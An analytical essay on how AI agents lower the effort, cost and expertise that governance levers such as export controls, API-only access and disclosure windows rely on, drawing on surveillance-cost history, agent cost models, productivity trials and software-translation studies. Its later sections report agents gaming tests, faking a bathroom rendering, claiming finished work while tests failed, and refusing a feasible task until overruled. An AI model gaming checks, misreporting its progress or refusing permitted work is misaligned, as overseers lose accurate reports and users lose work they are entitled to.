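# How AI agents remove the difficulties that AI governance relies on

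## What friction is and how rules come to depend on it

AI governance is the attempt to influence who can build and use artificial intelligence, and how. Governments use statutes, export rules and conditions on public contracts. Companies set terms of service and decide which models to release, and researchers have norms about which results to keep to themselves. Any rule, norm or practice that people use for this purpose is a *governance lever*.

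Many governance levers work partly because they are a nuisance to get around. Someone who wants to do what a lever discourages may have to rewrite a large program, hire a rare specialist or spend a year on trial and error, and many people in that position never start. *Friction* is the effort, time, skill or expense that an act requires, apart from any legal ban on it or physical shortage of what it needs.

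Friction differs from legal prohibition and physical scarcity because labour can overcome it. A legal prohibition deters people by threatening a penalty, and a person who expects to gain more from breaking the law than they would lose from the likely penalty may well break it. Physical scarcity limits how much of something there is. If factories make only so many advanced chips in a year, cleverness will not give everybody one. Cheaper skilled labour therefore lowers friction without changing the law or the number of chips. Some levers, such as American export controls on AI chips, combine all three barriers. A friction is *load-bearing* for a lever if the lever would stop working without it.

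Four kinds of friction matter most for AI. Switching costs are the expense and disruption a customer faces when changing supplier, product or platform. Engineering effort is the work of designing, writing and debugging a system. Porting difficulty is the trouble of making software written for one system run on another. Scarce expertise is the shortage of people who know how to do something, and it is worst where the skill comes from practice and nobody has fully written it down. All four involve delay, and sometimes the delay is what matters. For example, a software company that publishes a security fix relies on its customers installing it before attackers work out what it repairs.

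### Protection by cost

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) explained how difficulty can restrict behaviour as law does. He began from Lawrence Lessig's observation that four things regulate behaviour: law, markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world. People sometimes arrange the physical world on purpose to restrict behaviour, as when they put up a fence. Surden focused on difficulties that nobody designed, which arise when the technology of the day makes some conduct too laborious to be common. He called them *latent structural constraints*.

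One of his examples is the paper court file. Court records in the United States are public, and some contain Social Security numbers and financial details. A stranger who wanted them had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search thousands of pages by hand, so hardly anyone did it on a large scale. Putting searchable court documents on public websites removed that protection without requiring any change to the rule on who may read a court file.

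Surden argued that the people in those files had lost something very like a right. He adopted the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's view that a right of this sort consists in other people's duty to refrain from doing something. If cost makes others refrain just as reliably, it has the same effect as that duty, and a technology that removes the cost has the same effect as a repeal. He called this change a *rights-shift*. After a rights-shift, a legislature can present a new law as the continuation of an old protection, which may be easier to pass than a new one.

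Surden also offered an explanation for why these losses tend to be abrupt. Drivers can break a speed limit by a little or a lot, and the fine can rise with the offence, but a technical barrier usually either stops the conduct or does not. The cost of the conduct may fall for years with no visible effect while it is still more than the conduct is worth to most people. Once it falls below that point, the conduct becomes common quite quickly. In 2007 Surden gave the example of sequencing a stranger's DNA to find out which diseases they might develop. Expense prevented this at the time, and he called the constraint fragile.

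### The price of following a car

Surden offered no figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, supplied some for one activity, following a suspect around the clock. They counted wages, fuel and service fees, and left out the purchase of equipment and the later work of studying the data. An FBI agent came to about $50 an hour. Following a car without being noticed takes five cars, one for each direction the suspect might turn and one to move ahead, so the hourly bill is $250 for agents and $25 for running the cars. Their estimates for four methods are these:

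| Method | Agents on duty throughout | One day | 28 days | Per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 5 | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car and a radio beeper | 2 | $2,720 | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | 0 | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | 0 | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

The beeper, a transmitter that a following car can pick up from a few miles away, cut the hourly cost of tracking a suspect by about 60%. GPS then cut the remaining cost by more than 99%, because it needs far less of agents' time. With a beeper, two agents still have to drive behind the suspect. A GPS device takes four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, plus a subscription of about $40 a month, and runs unattended in between.

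The saving also grows the longer the tracking lasts. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds*, quoted Soltani as saying that GPS tracking was 28 times cheaper than assigning officers. That figure matches the costs for a single day, which are $240 for GPS tracking and $6,600 for officers. Over 28 days, officers cost 770 times as much as GPS tracking.

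The law did not change through most of this. In rulings of 1983 and 1984 on beepers, the US Supreme Court had indicated that people could not reasonably expect privacy in their movements on public roads. This did little harm while following someone took a team of agents. By 2012, when the Court decided *United States v. Jones*, a case about 28 days of GPS tracking, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Bankston and Soltani calculated that following that many people by car would have required 15,000 agents, even if they never slept, and the Bureau had 13,785. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Jones* that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

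All nine justices in *Jones* found that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches and seizures. But the majority relied on officers having physically attached a device to the car, which phone tracking doesn't require. In August 2009, Sprint was already charging police $30 a month per target for phone tracking. The U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on location histories held by Google until *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), when it held that police had conducted a search by obtaining a robbery suspect's data from the company. Crocker and Lynch (2026), in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, stress that the decision covers even short-term tracking. The vote was 6–3, and as Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, the Court did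 not ban police access to such histories.

Bankston and Soltani proposed treating a tenfold fall in cost as the loss of a protection, though they admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary. It sorts the precedents correctly, since the beeper falls short of it and GPS passes it easily, but they chose it with those precedents in view. A court that compared each new technique only with the one just before it would also miss two successive fivefold falls, which are each below the threshold but together make a twenty-five-fold fall.

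### Agents, checkers and skilled labour

An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. For example, if a program fails on a new machine, an agent can edit the code, run it, read the error message and edit again. Agents do best when they have a *checker*, an automatic test of whether their output is right. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% after 10 attempts, 92% after 50 and over 99% after 100. It would need 20 attempts on average, so at $2 per attempt, a solution would cost about $40. Without the checker, 50 attempts would still produce about two or three good answers, but finding them would take the expertise the user was hoping to do without.

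Retrying works less well than this in practice, because a model that misunderstands a problem is likely to misunderstand it again. If the chance of success is zero, retrying achieves nothing. Checkers also have gaps. A test that covers half of what a program should do will pass a program that does only that half. Still, the comparison with surveillance is fair. A coding assistant that makes an expert twice as fast is like the beeper, because the expert still has to be there. An agent that works through the night against a checker is more like the GPS device, because it can keep working without the expert.

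The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Levels of Friction*, applied this way of thinking to AI in general. He ranks activities on a scale from 0 to 6:

- Level 0: automatic, the default, or heavily subsidised.
- Level 1: legal and everywhere, with minimal friction.
- Level 2: available but annoying.
- Level 3: illegal or tricky, with some risk of real trouble.
- Level 4: illegal, and the authorities will try to stop it.
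- Level 5: something like terrorism, which governments will move the world to prevent.
- Level 6: physically impossible.

Current AI, he argues, takes many tasks at level 2 and moves them to level 1 or even 0.

Mowshowitz usually welcomes that, since he thinks friction is bad by default. But removing friction causes trouble when it served a purpose, and he lists five purposes it might serve. It may hold back harmful acts, or stop people from exploiting a generous offer on a large scale. It may give a signal value because sending it took effort, as with a handwritten thank-you note. It may ration something scarce, such as an employer's attention. Or it may keep two alternatives in balance, so that making one easier leads more people to choose it. Job applications are his most concrete case. Applying used to be tedious enough that an employer could advertise a job and read the applications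 that came in. He reports that in the software industry, AI-assisted applications have made public portals useless. He expects similar trouble in the courts if filing a lawsuit becomes easy, and offices that answer public requests face the same risk.

Mowshowitz argues from examples rather than measurements, so his essay is better evidence of where to look than of how much has changed. His scale deliberately combines legal and practical barriers, because he is interested in how hard a thing is to do in practice. Building a house is legal, for example, but the obstacles can push it to level 3 or 4. The combined scale hides too much to be a good guide to the effect of AI agents. Two activities may both be at level 3, one because a statute forbids it and the other because it takes a year of expert work, and cheap expert labour makes only the second easier. The same problem affects his proposal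 for AI, which is to keep most uses at level 1 and the development of models that might kill everyone at level 2, with the means ready to raise it to level 3 or 4 at once. Whether development would stay at level 2 depends on which obstacles put it there.

Friction can also be deliberate. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects cases in which engineers made a system slower than it needed to be to protect something else, such as fairness or trust. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which adds a delay of 350 microseconds and reduces the advantage of high-speed traders. An iPhone allows four wrong passcodes without delay, then imposes waits that grow from one minute to an hour by the ninth, which barely affects an owner who mistypes but stops a thief who is guessing. Ohm and Frankle presented this as a way to carry out Surden's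 advice: where technology has removed a useful obstacle, a regulator can order a new one and adjust its size. Some of these obstacles last longer than others. Captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, depend on mental tasks that were easy for people and hard for machines, and even in 2018 Ohm and Frankle added the words "for now". Better software can weaken a captcha, but it can't remove the delay created by IEX's cable.

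### The case against relying on friction

Friction hinders harmless conduct along with harmful conduct. The labour of searching paper files held back snoops, but also historians and journalists. Ohm and Frankle cite a figure of 150,000 hours wasted on captchas every day, mostly by people who have done nothing wrong. Mowshowitz adds that wasted time benefits no one, whereas the money from a tax at least goes to somebody. Surden concluded that when a technology removes a difficulty, society should restrain only the conduct it knows to be harmful. This seems right as a starting point, but it gives too little weight to how well friction limits conduct on a large scale. When following a suspect cost $184,800 a month, the police could still follow one who mattered enough, but they could not follow everybody. Friction of that kind is a good defence against ten thousand casual adversaries, though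 it does little to stop a single rich and determined one.

A second objection to relying on friction is that usually nobody chose to do so. Surden observed that society comes to rely on a difficulty arbitrarily, because it happened to exist when the question of regulating the conduct might have come up. No one set the difficulty at a sensible level, and as long as the unwanted conduct stays rare, policymakers have little reason to ask why. They may think a rule is preventing the conduct when the difficulty is. They may also assume that the absence of a law reflects a decision that none was needed, when no one considered the matter.

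Friction can disappear without a vote, which is the most serious problem for anyone who depends on it. A statute is repealed on a known date, after its opponents have had a chance to speak, but when something simply becomes easier to do, the people this exposes may find out only once they have been harmed. A law can't fully replace the lost friction. Enough difficulty stops people before they act and requires no inspectors, while a law mostly punishes them afterwards, if someone catches them. Surden accepted that a person who gives up protection by friction for protection by law may end up with less.

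## How to test whether a policy depends on friction

Because friction can disappear without anybody announcing it, someone has to go and look. A reviewer who wants to know whether a lever still works can take six steps:

1. Name the actor and the act that the lever should prevent. "Keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands" is too vague to test. "Stopping a company in an embargoed country from training a large model" is specific enough.
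2. List every barrier between that actor and that act, including barriers that nobody put there on purpose.
3. Sort each barrier as legal, physical or friction, and split any barrier that mixes them.
4. Suppose that skilled effort were free, and see what would still stop the actor.
5. Estimate what the act costs now that agents can do part of the work, and compare that with what the act is worth to the actor.
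6. Set a date or an event for repeating the test.

A policy aimed at several kinds of actor needs a separate test for each. Terms of service that deter a student may not deter an intelligence agency, and a result averaged across the two would be inaccurate for both.

It is hard to tell whether a policy depends on friction, because a law and a practical difficulty often discourage the same act. One test is to imagine that a legislature repealed the penalty. If the act would still be rare, the difficulty is keeping it rare.

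The assumption that effort is free is deliberately extreme. If a policy would still work under it, cheaper labour can't undermine the policy, and the reviewer can stop there. If it wouldn't, the policy depends on friction, but it may keep working for some time because effort still costs something. The reviewer should therefore estimate that cost next, based on the models this particular actor can get, which may be months behind the best ones.

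Laws can pass the free-effort step too easily. A law remains in force when effort becomes free, but the authorities planned their enforcement for the number of offenders they had. Suppose a forbidden piece of software takes ten engineers a year to write. Few people will try, and those who do leave payroll records and ten potential witnesses. If an agent can write the software, many more people may break the law, with far fewer witnesses. A prohibition should count as a surviving barrier only if the authorities could still catch enough of this larger number of offenders.

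### Six levers, sorted

The table applies the sorting to six levers. One is *API-only access*, which means that customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers and never receive the model itself. (An API, or application programming interface, is a way for one program to use another.) Another is a *vulnerability disclosure window*, the time that someone who finds a software flaw gives the maker to fix it before publishing the details.

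| Lever | Act to prevent | Legal barrier | Physical barrier | Friction | What remains if skilled effort is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | A developer in an embargoed country trains or runs advanced models on a large scale | Export licences; penalties for sellers and smugglers | Limited output of advanced chips | Rewriting software for chips outside the rules | The law and the shortage of chips |
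| API-only access | A customer copies the model, or uses it for something the developer blocks | Contract; computer-crime law | The model stays on the developer's servers | Getting past safeguards; building a comparable model | The servers, if their security holds, and any vetting of customers |
| Disclosure windows | An attacker uses a flaw before a fix exists | Computer-crime law | None | Finding the same flaw independently and working out how to use it | The law, mostly after the harm |
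| Withheld research methods | A rival or a hostile group repeats the work | Trade-secret law; confidentiality agreements | Computing power, data or materials, where the work needs a lot of them | Working out the missing method | Any shortage of computing power, data or materials |
| Suppliers' terms of use | A customer puts a product to a forbidden use | Contract | None, though the supplier can close the account | Moving to another supplier | The contract, until the customer leaves |
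| Controls that count on rare laboratory skill | Someone with published instructions makes a dangerous material | Weapons law; licences for ingredients | Ingredients and equipment | Skill that comes from practice at the bench | The law, ingredients and equipment |

Disclosure windows look the most exposed. No physical barrier stops an attack, and the law mostly applies afterwards, so these windows depend on attackers not finding the flaw before it is fixed. Chip controls look the least exposed because abundant programming labour can't manufacture chips, although it could make a poor chip more useful.

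API-only access combines barriers that will weaken at different rates. In June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying Claude model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public version, Fable, passes queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, which happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the newest Mythos through verification programmes. An applicant who fails verification can't fix that by programming. Fable's safeguards are more like friction, because their strength depends partly on how much persistence it takes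 to get past them.

Withholding a method gives less protection than it may seem to. Trade-secret law punishes theft but leaves anyone free to discover the same thing independently. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's lead only for as long as its rivals would need to work out the methods themselves.

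For laboratory skill, "free effort" could mean free advice or free manual skill. An agent can give advice at any hour for almost nothing, but it doesn't supply manual skill. A reviewer should therefore ask separately what would happen in each case.

### The cost of an agent's work

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, offer a starting point for the cost estimate. They divide the price of one attempt by the model's chance of success, which gives the expected price of one correct answer, and compare that with the fee of a human expert. Their test problems came with answer keys, so they could leave out the labour of checking. Someone who is porting a program to another system has no answer key and must also put the result into service. Adding those two expenses gives:

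expected cost = (a + v)/p + i

Here *a* is the cost of an attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it succeeds, and *i* the cost of using the result. The user needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and incurs *a* and *v* on each attempt but *i* only once.

Take an invented example. Porting a certain program costs $120,000 by hand. An agent's attempt costs $500, checking it costs $1,500, and putting a good version into service costs $10,000. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, it needs four attempts on average, and the port costs $2,000 × 4 + $10,000 = $18,000. If it succeeds 2% of the time, it needs 50 attempts, and the port costs $110,000, hardly less than the human price. The next table shows what happens to both totals if either the attempts or the checks become free:

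| Invented port | Success rate 25% | Success rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $18,000 | $110,000 |
| Attempts free, checks $1,500 | $16,000 | $85,000 |
| Attempts $500, checks free | $12,000 | $35,000 |

The price of the model matters least here, because checking makes up three-quarters of the cost of each round and the success rate determines how many rounds there are. Real attempts often cost much less than $500, so checking is an even larger share of the total. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports an average of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of nine test suites. An hour of an engineer's time could easily cost more than that.

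A low success rate also makes checking less reliable. Suppose that 2% of attempts are good, and that a check passes every good attempt but also 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will pass 20 good ones and 49 bad ones, so about seven in ten of those that pass will be bad. If 25% of attempts were good, the same check would pass 250 good ones and about 38 bad ones.

The formula can also help reviewers choose what should trigger a new review. If a company would gain $50,000 from the port, it won't pay $120,000 for engineers to do the work or $110,000 for an agent with a 2% success rate. With the other prices unchanged, the agent becomes worth using at a success rate of 5%, when the port costs exactly $50,000. A reviewer could test each major new model on ports of this kind and reopen the policy when one gets near 5%, because the agent becomes worth using long before it is reliable.

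All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The 63 runs cost $75 in total, and the model passed 58 of them, but it failed one task all three times. If every run had an independent 92% chance of passing, the chance of the model failing at least one task all three times would be only about 1%. More likely, this task was too hard for the model.

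The difference can be large. Suppose the agent in the invented example succeeds half the time on half of all programs and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 25%, and the formula still gives $18,000. But the ports it can do cost about $14,000 each, and it will never complete the others, however many times it tries. A company that gives up after five failures and hires engineers will spend an average of about $74,000 per program. For a governance lever, though, the average is probably the wrong measure, because half of the programs have lost nearly all of their protection and half have lost none. Whether the lever still works depends on which programs the actor needs.

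The formula accounts for money but not time, and disclosure windows depend on time. O'Shei puts the average task for Fable 5.2 at 45 minutes. Fifty such attempts would take 37.5 hours in sequence. Unlike a human expert, the agent can be copied, so someone who can pay for fifty copies could finish all the attempts in 45 minutes.

### Where friction should fall first

The cost model leads to four predictions about where agents will remove friction soonest:

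- **Work that is digital throughout.** An agent can make the whole attempt itself, and many copies can work at once. Any step that needs a person to handle equipment raises the cost of every attempt.
- **Work with a checker.** Automatic checking cuts *v* to almost nothing.
- **Well-documented work.** Manuals, public code and worked examples raise *p*, both in training and when an agent looks something up.
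- **Work that tolerates failed attempts.** A program that crashes on a test machine costs little. A failed attempt that ruins a rare sample or alerts a defender costs much more, and may rule out another try.

Translating software between programming languages has all four features, while growing a difficult organism in a laboratory has perhaps one. The predictions would be wrong if agents replaced laboratory skill before they replaced the work of translating software.

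Within programming, friction tends to fall first where the work takes people least time, but this pattern holds poorly across different kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared agents' success rates with the hours professionals spent on a wide range of freelance projects. Agents did no worse on the long projects than on the short ones. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

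Some evidence already suggests that clear goals matter. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of their employer, Epoch AI, which researches AI progress. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that checking whether the code ran would not have caught.

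### Demonstrations and trials

A single demonstration establishes that *p* is above zero. It doesn't show how much money and work a success takes, because the number of earlier failures is unknown. Sometimes one success is enough to matter, as when a leaked method can't be withdrawn. For most levers, the reviewer needs to know the number of attempts, the money spent and the hours that experts put in. A few failures are also weak evidence that an agent can't do the task. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 42% chance of failing three times in a row, so a sceptic who tries it three times could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

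Controlled trials avoid that problem, but they take time, and the models they test may be obsolete by the time the results appear. For example, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI tools from the summer of 2024 cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They warned that the figure might not apply to other tools or later dates.

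*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) then found the opposite. In this METR trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI, which at the time mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, but the now-famous slowdown is no longer a good guide to what AI does for programmers.

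To update its estimate, METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true saving was probably larger because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

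Other people have made the figures sound firmer than they are. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects reports that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and estimated that AI sped up work by 6% across the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks mattered, although 12% is still modest.

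The trial measured how much faster AI made expert developers who knew their projects well. A governance reviewer needs to know what AI lets people without that expertise do, because friction matters most to them. Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure that, since an agent that saves a specialist no time may still let a beginner do something that used to require a specialist.

### The Remote Labor Index

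The share of whole jobs that an agent can finish is a better measure of work done without an expert. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analyses, most of them bought from people who had done them for clients. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

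That figure was soon too out of date to be reassuring. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz, who devised the scale of friction levels, singles out Fable 5.2's gain from the model's many results and writes that it alone establishes that the model can handle previously impossible tasks.

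The rise in the success rate also lowers the cost of each accepted piece of work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted piece of work would have cost about $950 before checking, more than the average professional's $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $363. The comparison is rough, since failures are concentrated in certain projects and most attempts finished under the limit. Still, a higher success rate can make an agent cheaper than a professional even if the price of an attempt doesn't fall. People who review a policy only once a year could miss the whole change.

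Mazeika and colleagues left out of the index physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work that their evaluation website couldn't display, such as back-end programming (the part of software that users don't see). The last exclusion probably makes the index understate how well AI can code. A freelance client's standard may also differ from an employer's. Hong and colleagues found that the best models met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average in October 2026, and they counted this as failure because a person still had to find and fix every mistake. They had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. So Fable 5.2 could match a paid professional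 on two-fifths of freelance projects and still not be ready to take over a job at Epoch.

### Gamed tests and developers' claims

Agents sometimes satisfy a test without doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of GPT-5 cheating during an evaluation. Agents have also gamed benchmarks for kernels, the small programs that each perform one mathematical operation on an AI chip. In the Remote Labor Index, one project called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice that the picture was fake.

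The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its verdicts on the older models matched those of people, then applied it to two new models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. So an AI judge may be good enough to pick the best model, but a reviewer who put its success rates into the cost model would underestimate the number of attempts needed by a factor of two or three.

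Developers know most about their own models but have an interest in how people see them. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This is directly relevant to the friction of moving software between systems, but a reviewer can't use it to estimate *p* or *v*. Outside evaluators can help if the company lets them see enough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)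 reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Speed lost in review

Making one stage of a job faster may do little for the whole. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of producing software. If it takes 30% of the time and an agent makes it twice as fast, the project finishes only 15% sooner. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other 70% would remain, and it could grow if reviewers had to read more code of lower quality. AI users seem to notice something similar. When METR (2026) surveyed them, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of that work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

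Review protects a governance lever only if the actor needs the review. A company that ports its payment system has to be sure that the new version handles every case correctly, and will maintain it for years. Someone who wants a program to work once, on one machine, can skip the documentation, a colleague's comments and most of the testing. For that person *v* and *i* are both small, so a study of careful professionals will overstate the remaining friction.

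## Translating and rebuilding software

For most of the history of computing, software suppliers were protected by the labour it took to rewrite a program or work out how it was written, which agents now do cheaply. A company would stay with a supplier it disliked because leaving meant rewriting ten years of code. A software firm could sell its product to millions of people without much fear that one of them would work out how its programmers had written it.

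Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine code, which a computer can run. Most commercial products reach the customer as machine code only. *Translation* starts from the source code and produces the same program in another programming language. *Rewriting* starts from a description of what a program does, such as a manual or a set of tests, and produces new code that behaves the same way. *Reconstruction*, which programmers call decompilation, starts from the machine code and recovers source code that could have produced it. Each job has its own checker:

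| Job | Starting material | Checker | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The old source code | Run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results | Behaviour that no test exercises |
| Rewriting | A specification, tests or the original program in use | A test suite, or comparison with the original | Anything the tests leave out, such as speed |
| Reconstruction | The finished program | Compile the recovered code and compare it with the original, byte by byte | Whether a person can understand the code |

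Reconstruction has the strictest check. If every byte matches the original, the computer is running the same program, which will behave the same way even on unusual inputs.

### From C to Rust

Research on translation has focused on converting C code to Rust. C lets programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes in doing so cause many security flaws. Rust's rules prevent most of these mistakes, so many organisations would like to convert their old C code. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called TRACTOR to automate the translation.

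Running the model is already a minor part of the cost of translating software. Rustine, the system in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), translated whole C projects into Rust for $0.48 each on average and $2.39 at most. One of them, a compression program called zopfli, cost $0.71 to translate, compared with about $800 using an earlier system. With GPT-4o, a more expensive model, Rustine's translation would have cost about $11.

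Testing and repairing translated code can cost more than translating it. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) itemizes the costs of eight projects. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, translating the simpler ones cost under $3, though one difficult project cost $87.80. Each round of testing and repair then cost about $7 to $37, and a project may need several rounds.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better picture of the whole job. Interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, are hard to translate because their parts depend heavily on one another. In the study, agents translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each took between 28 and 90 hours and cost between $460 and $1,780. A person had to step in between one and eleven times per program, for about five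 minutes each time, so every program needed less than an hour of human attention.

All six translations passed every test that the agents could use. Wang and colleagues had also prepared separate tests that the agents never saw, and the translations passed between 62% and 92% of these. The supplied tests had exercised 74% to 88% of the lines in the original code, but a line that works on one input can fail on another. Most of the translations also ran more slowly than the originals, typically taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

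The agents did not report their own progress reliably. Some said they had finished when tests were still failing, and one declared a task infeasible until a person overruled it. Wang and colleagues had other agents check each claim and send unfinished work back. This checking is a large part of why the agents needed so little human help.

A bank could not use such a translation if it failed one in ten unseen tests, and finding the faults might well cost more than $1,780. But someone who needs only the tested features could use it immediately. Translation can also improve security. When Wang and colleagues put 20 old flaws back into one interpreter and translated it, the memory flaws disappeared.

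COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use, is probably the bigger commercial target. Banks' COBOL programs often run in batches, so a bank can feed the same day's transactions to the old program and the new one and compare the results. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* mentions in passing that a single blog post about COBOL sent IBM's shares down sharply in February 2026. IBM sells the mainframe computers on which much of this code runs, and investors evidently thought that part of its value lay in how hard its customers found it to leave. But investors' opinion about the future is no substitute for a record of completed migrations, including their costs and failures.

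### A compiler for $20,000

The best-documented rewrite by agents is a C compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes setting 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 to write one from scratch in early 2026. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

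Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. He warns that whatever checks the agents' work has to be nearly perfect, or they will solve the wrong problem. The $20,000 doesn't include his time or the labour of the people who wrote the test suites.

His account also shows how agents can use an existing product to build its replacement. When the 16 agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. To get them past this, Carlini had GCC, the established free compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile the rest, so that the agents could trace a failure to a small group of files. Any company that sells a product gives its imitators a similar reference.

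The compiler had serious faults. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with every optimisation switched off. Toward the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations but did not fully succeed. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. According to the programmer and blogger Willison, Lattner compared it to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team, and concluded that rewriting and translating code were becoming work for AI.

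Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. So a reviewer who had tested Opus 4.5 would have recorded a failure at a task that the next version completed.

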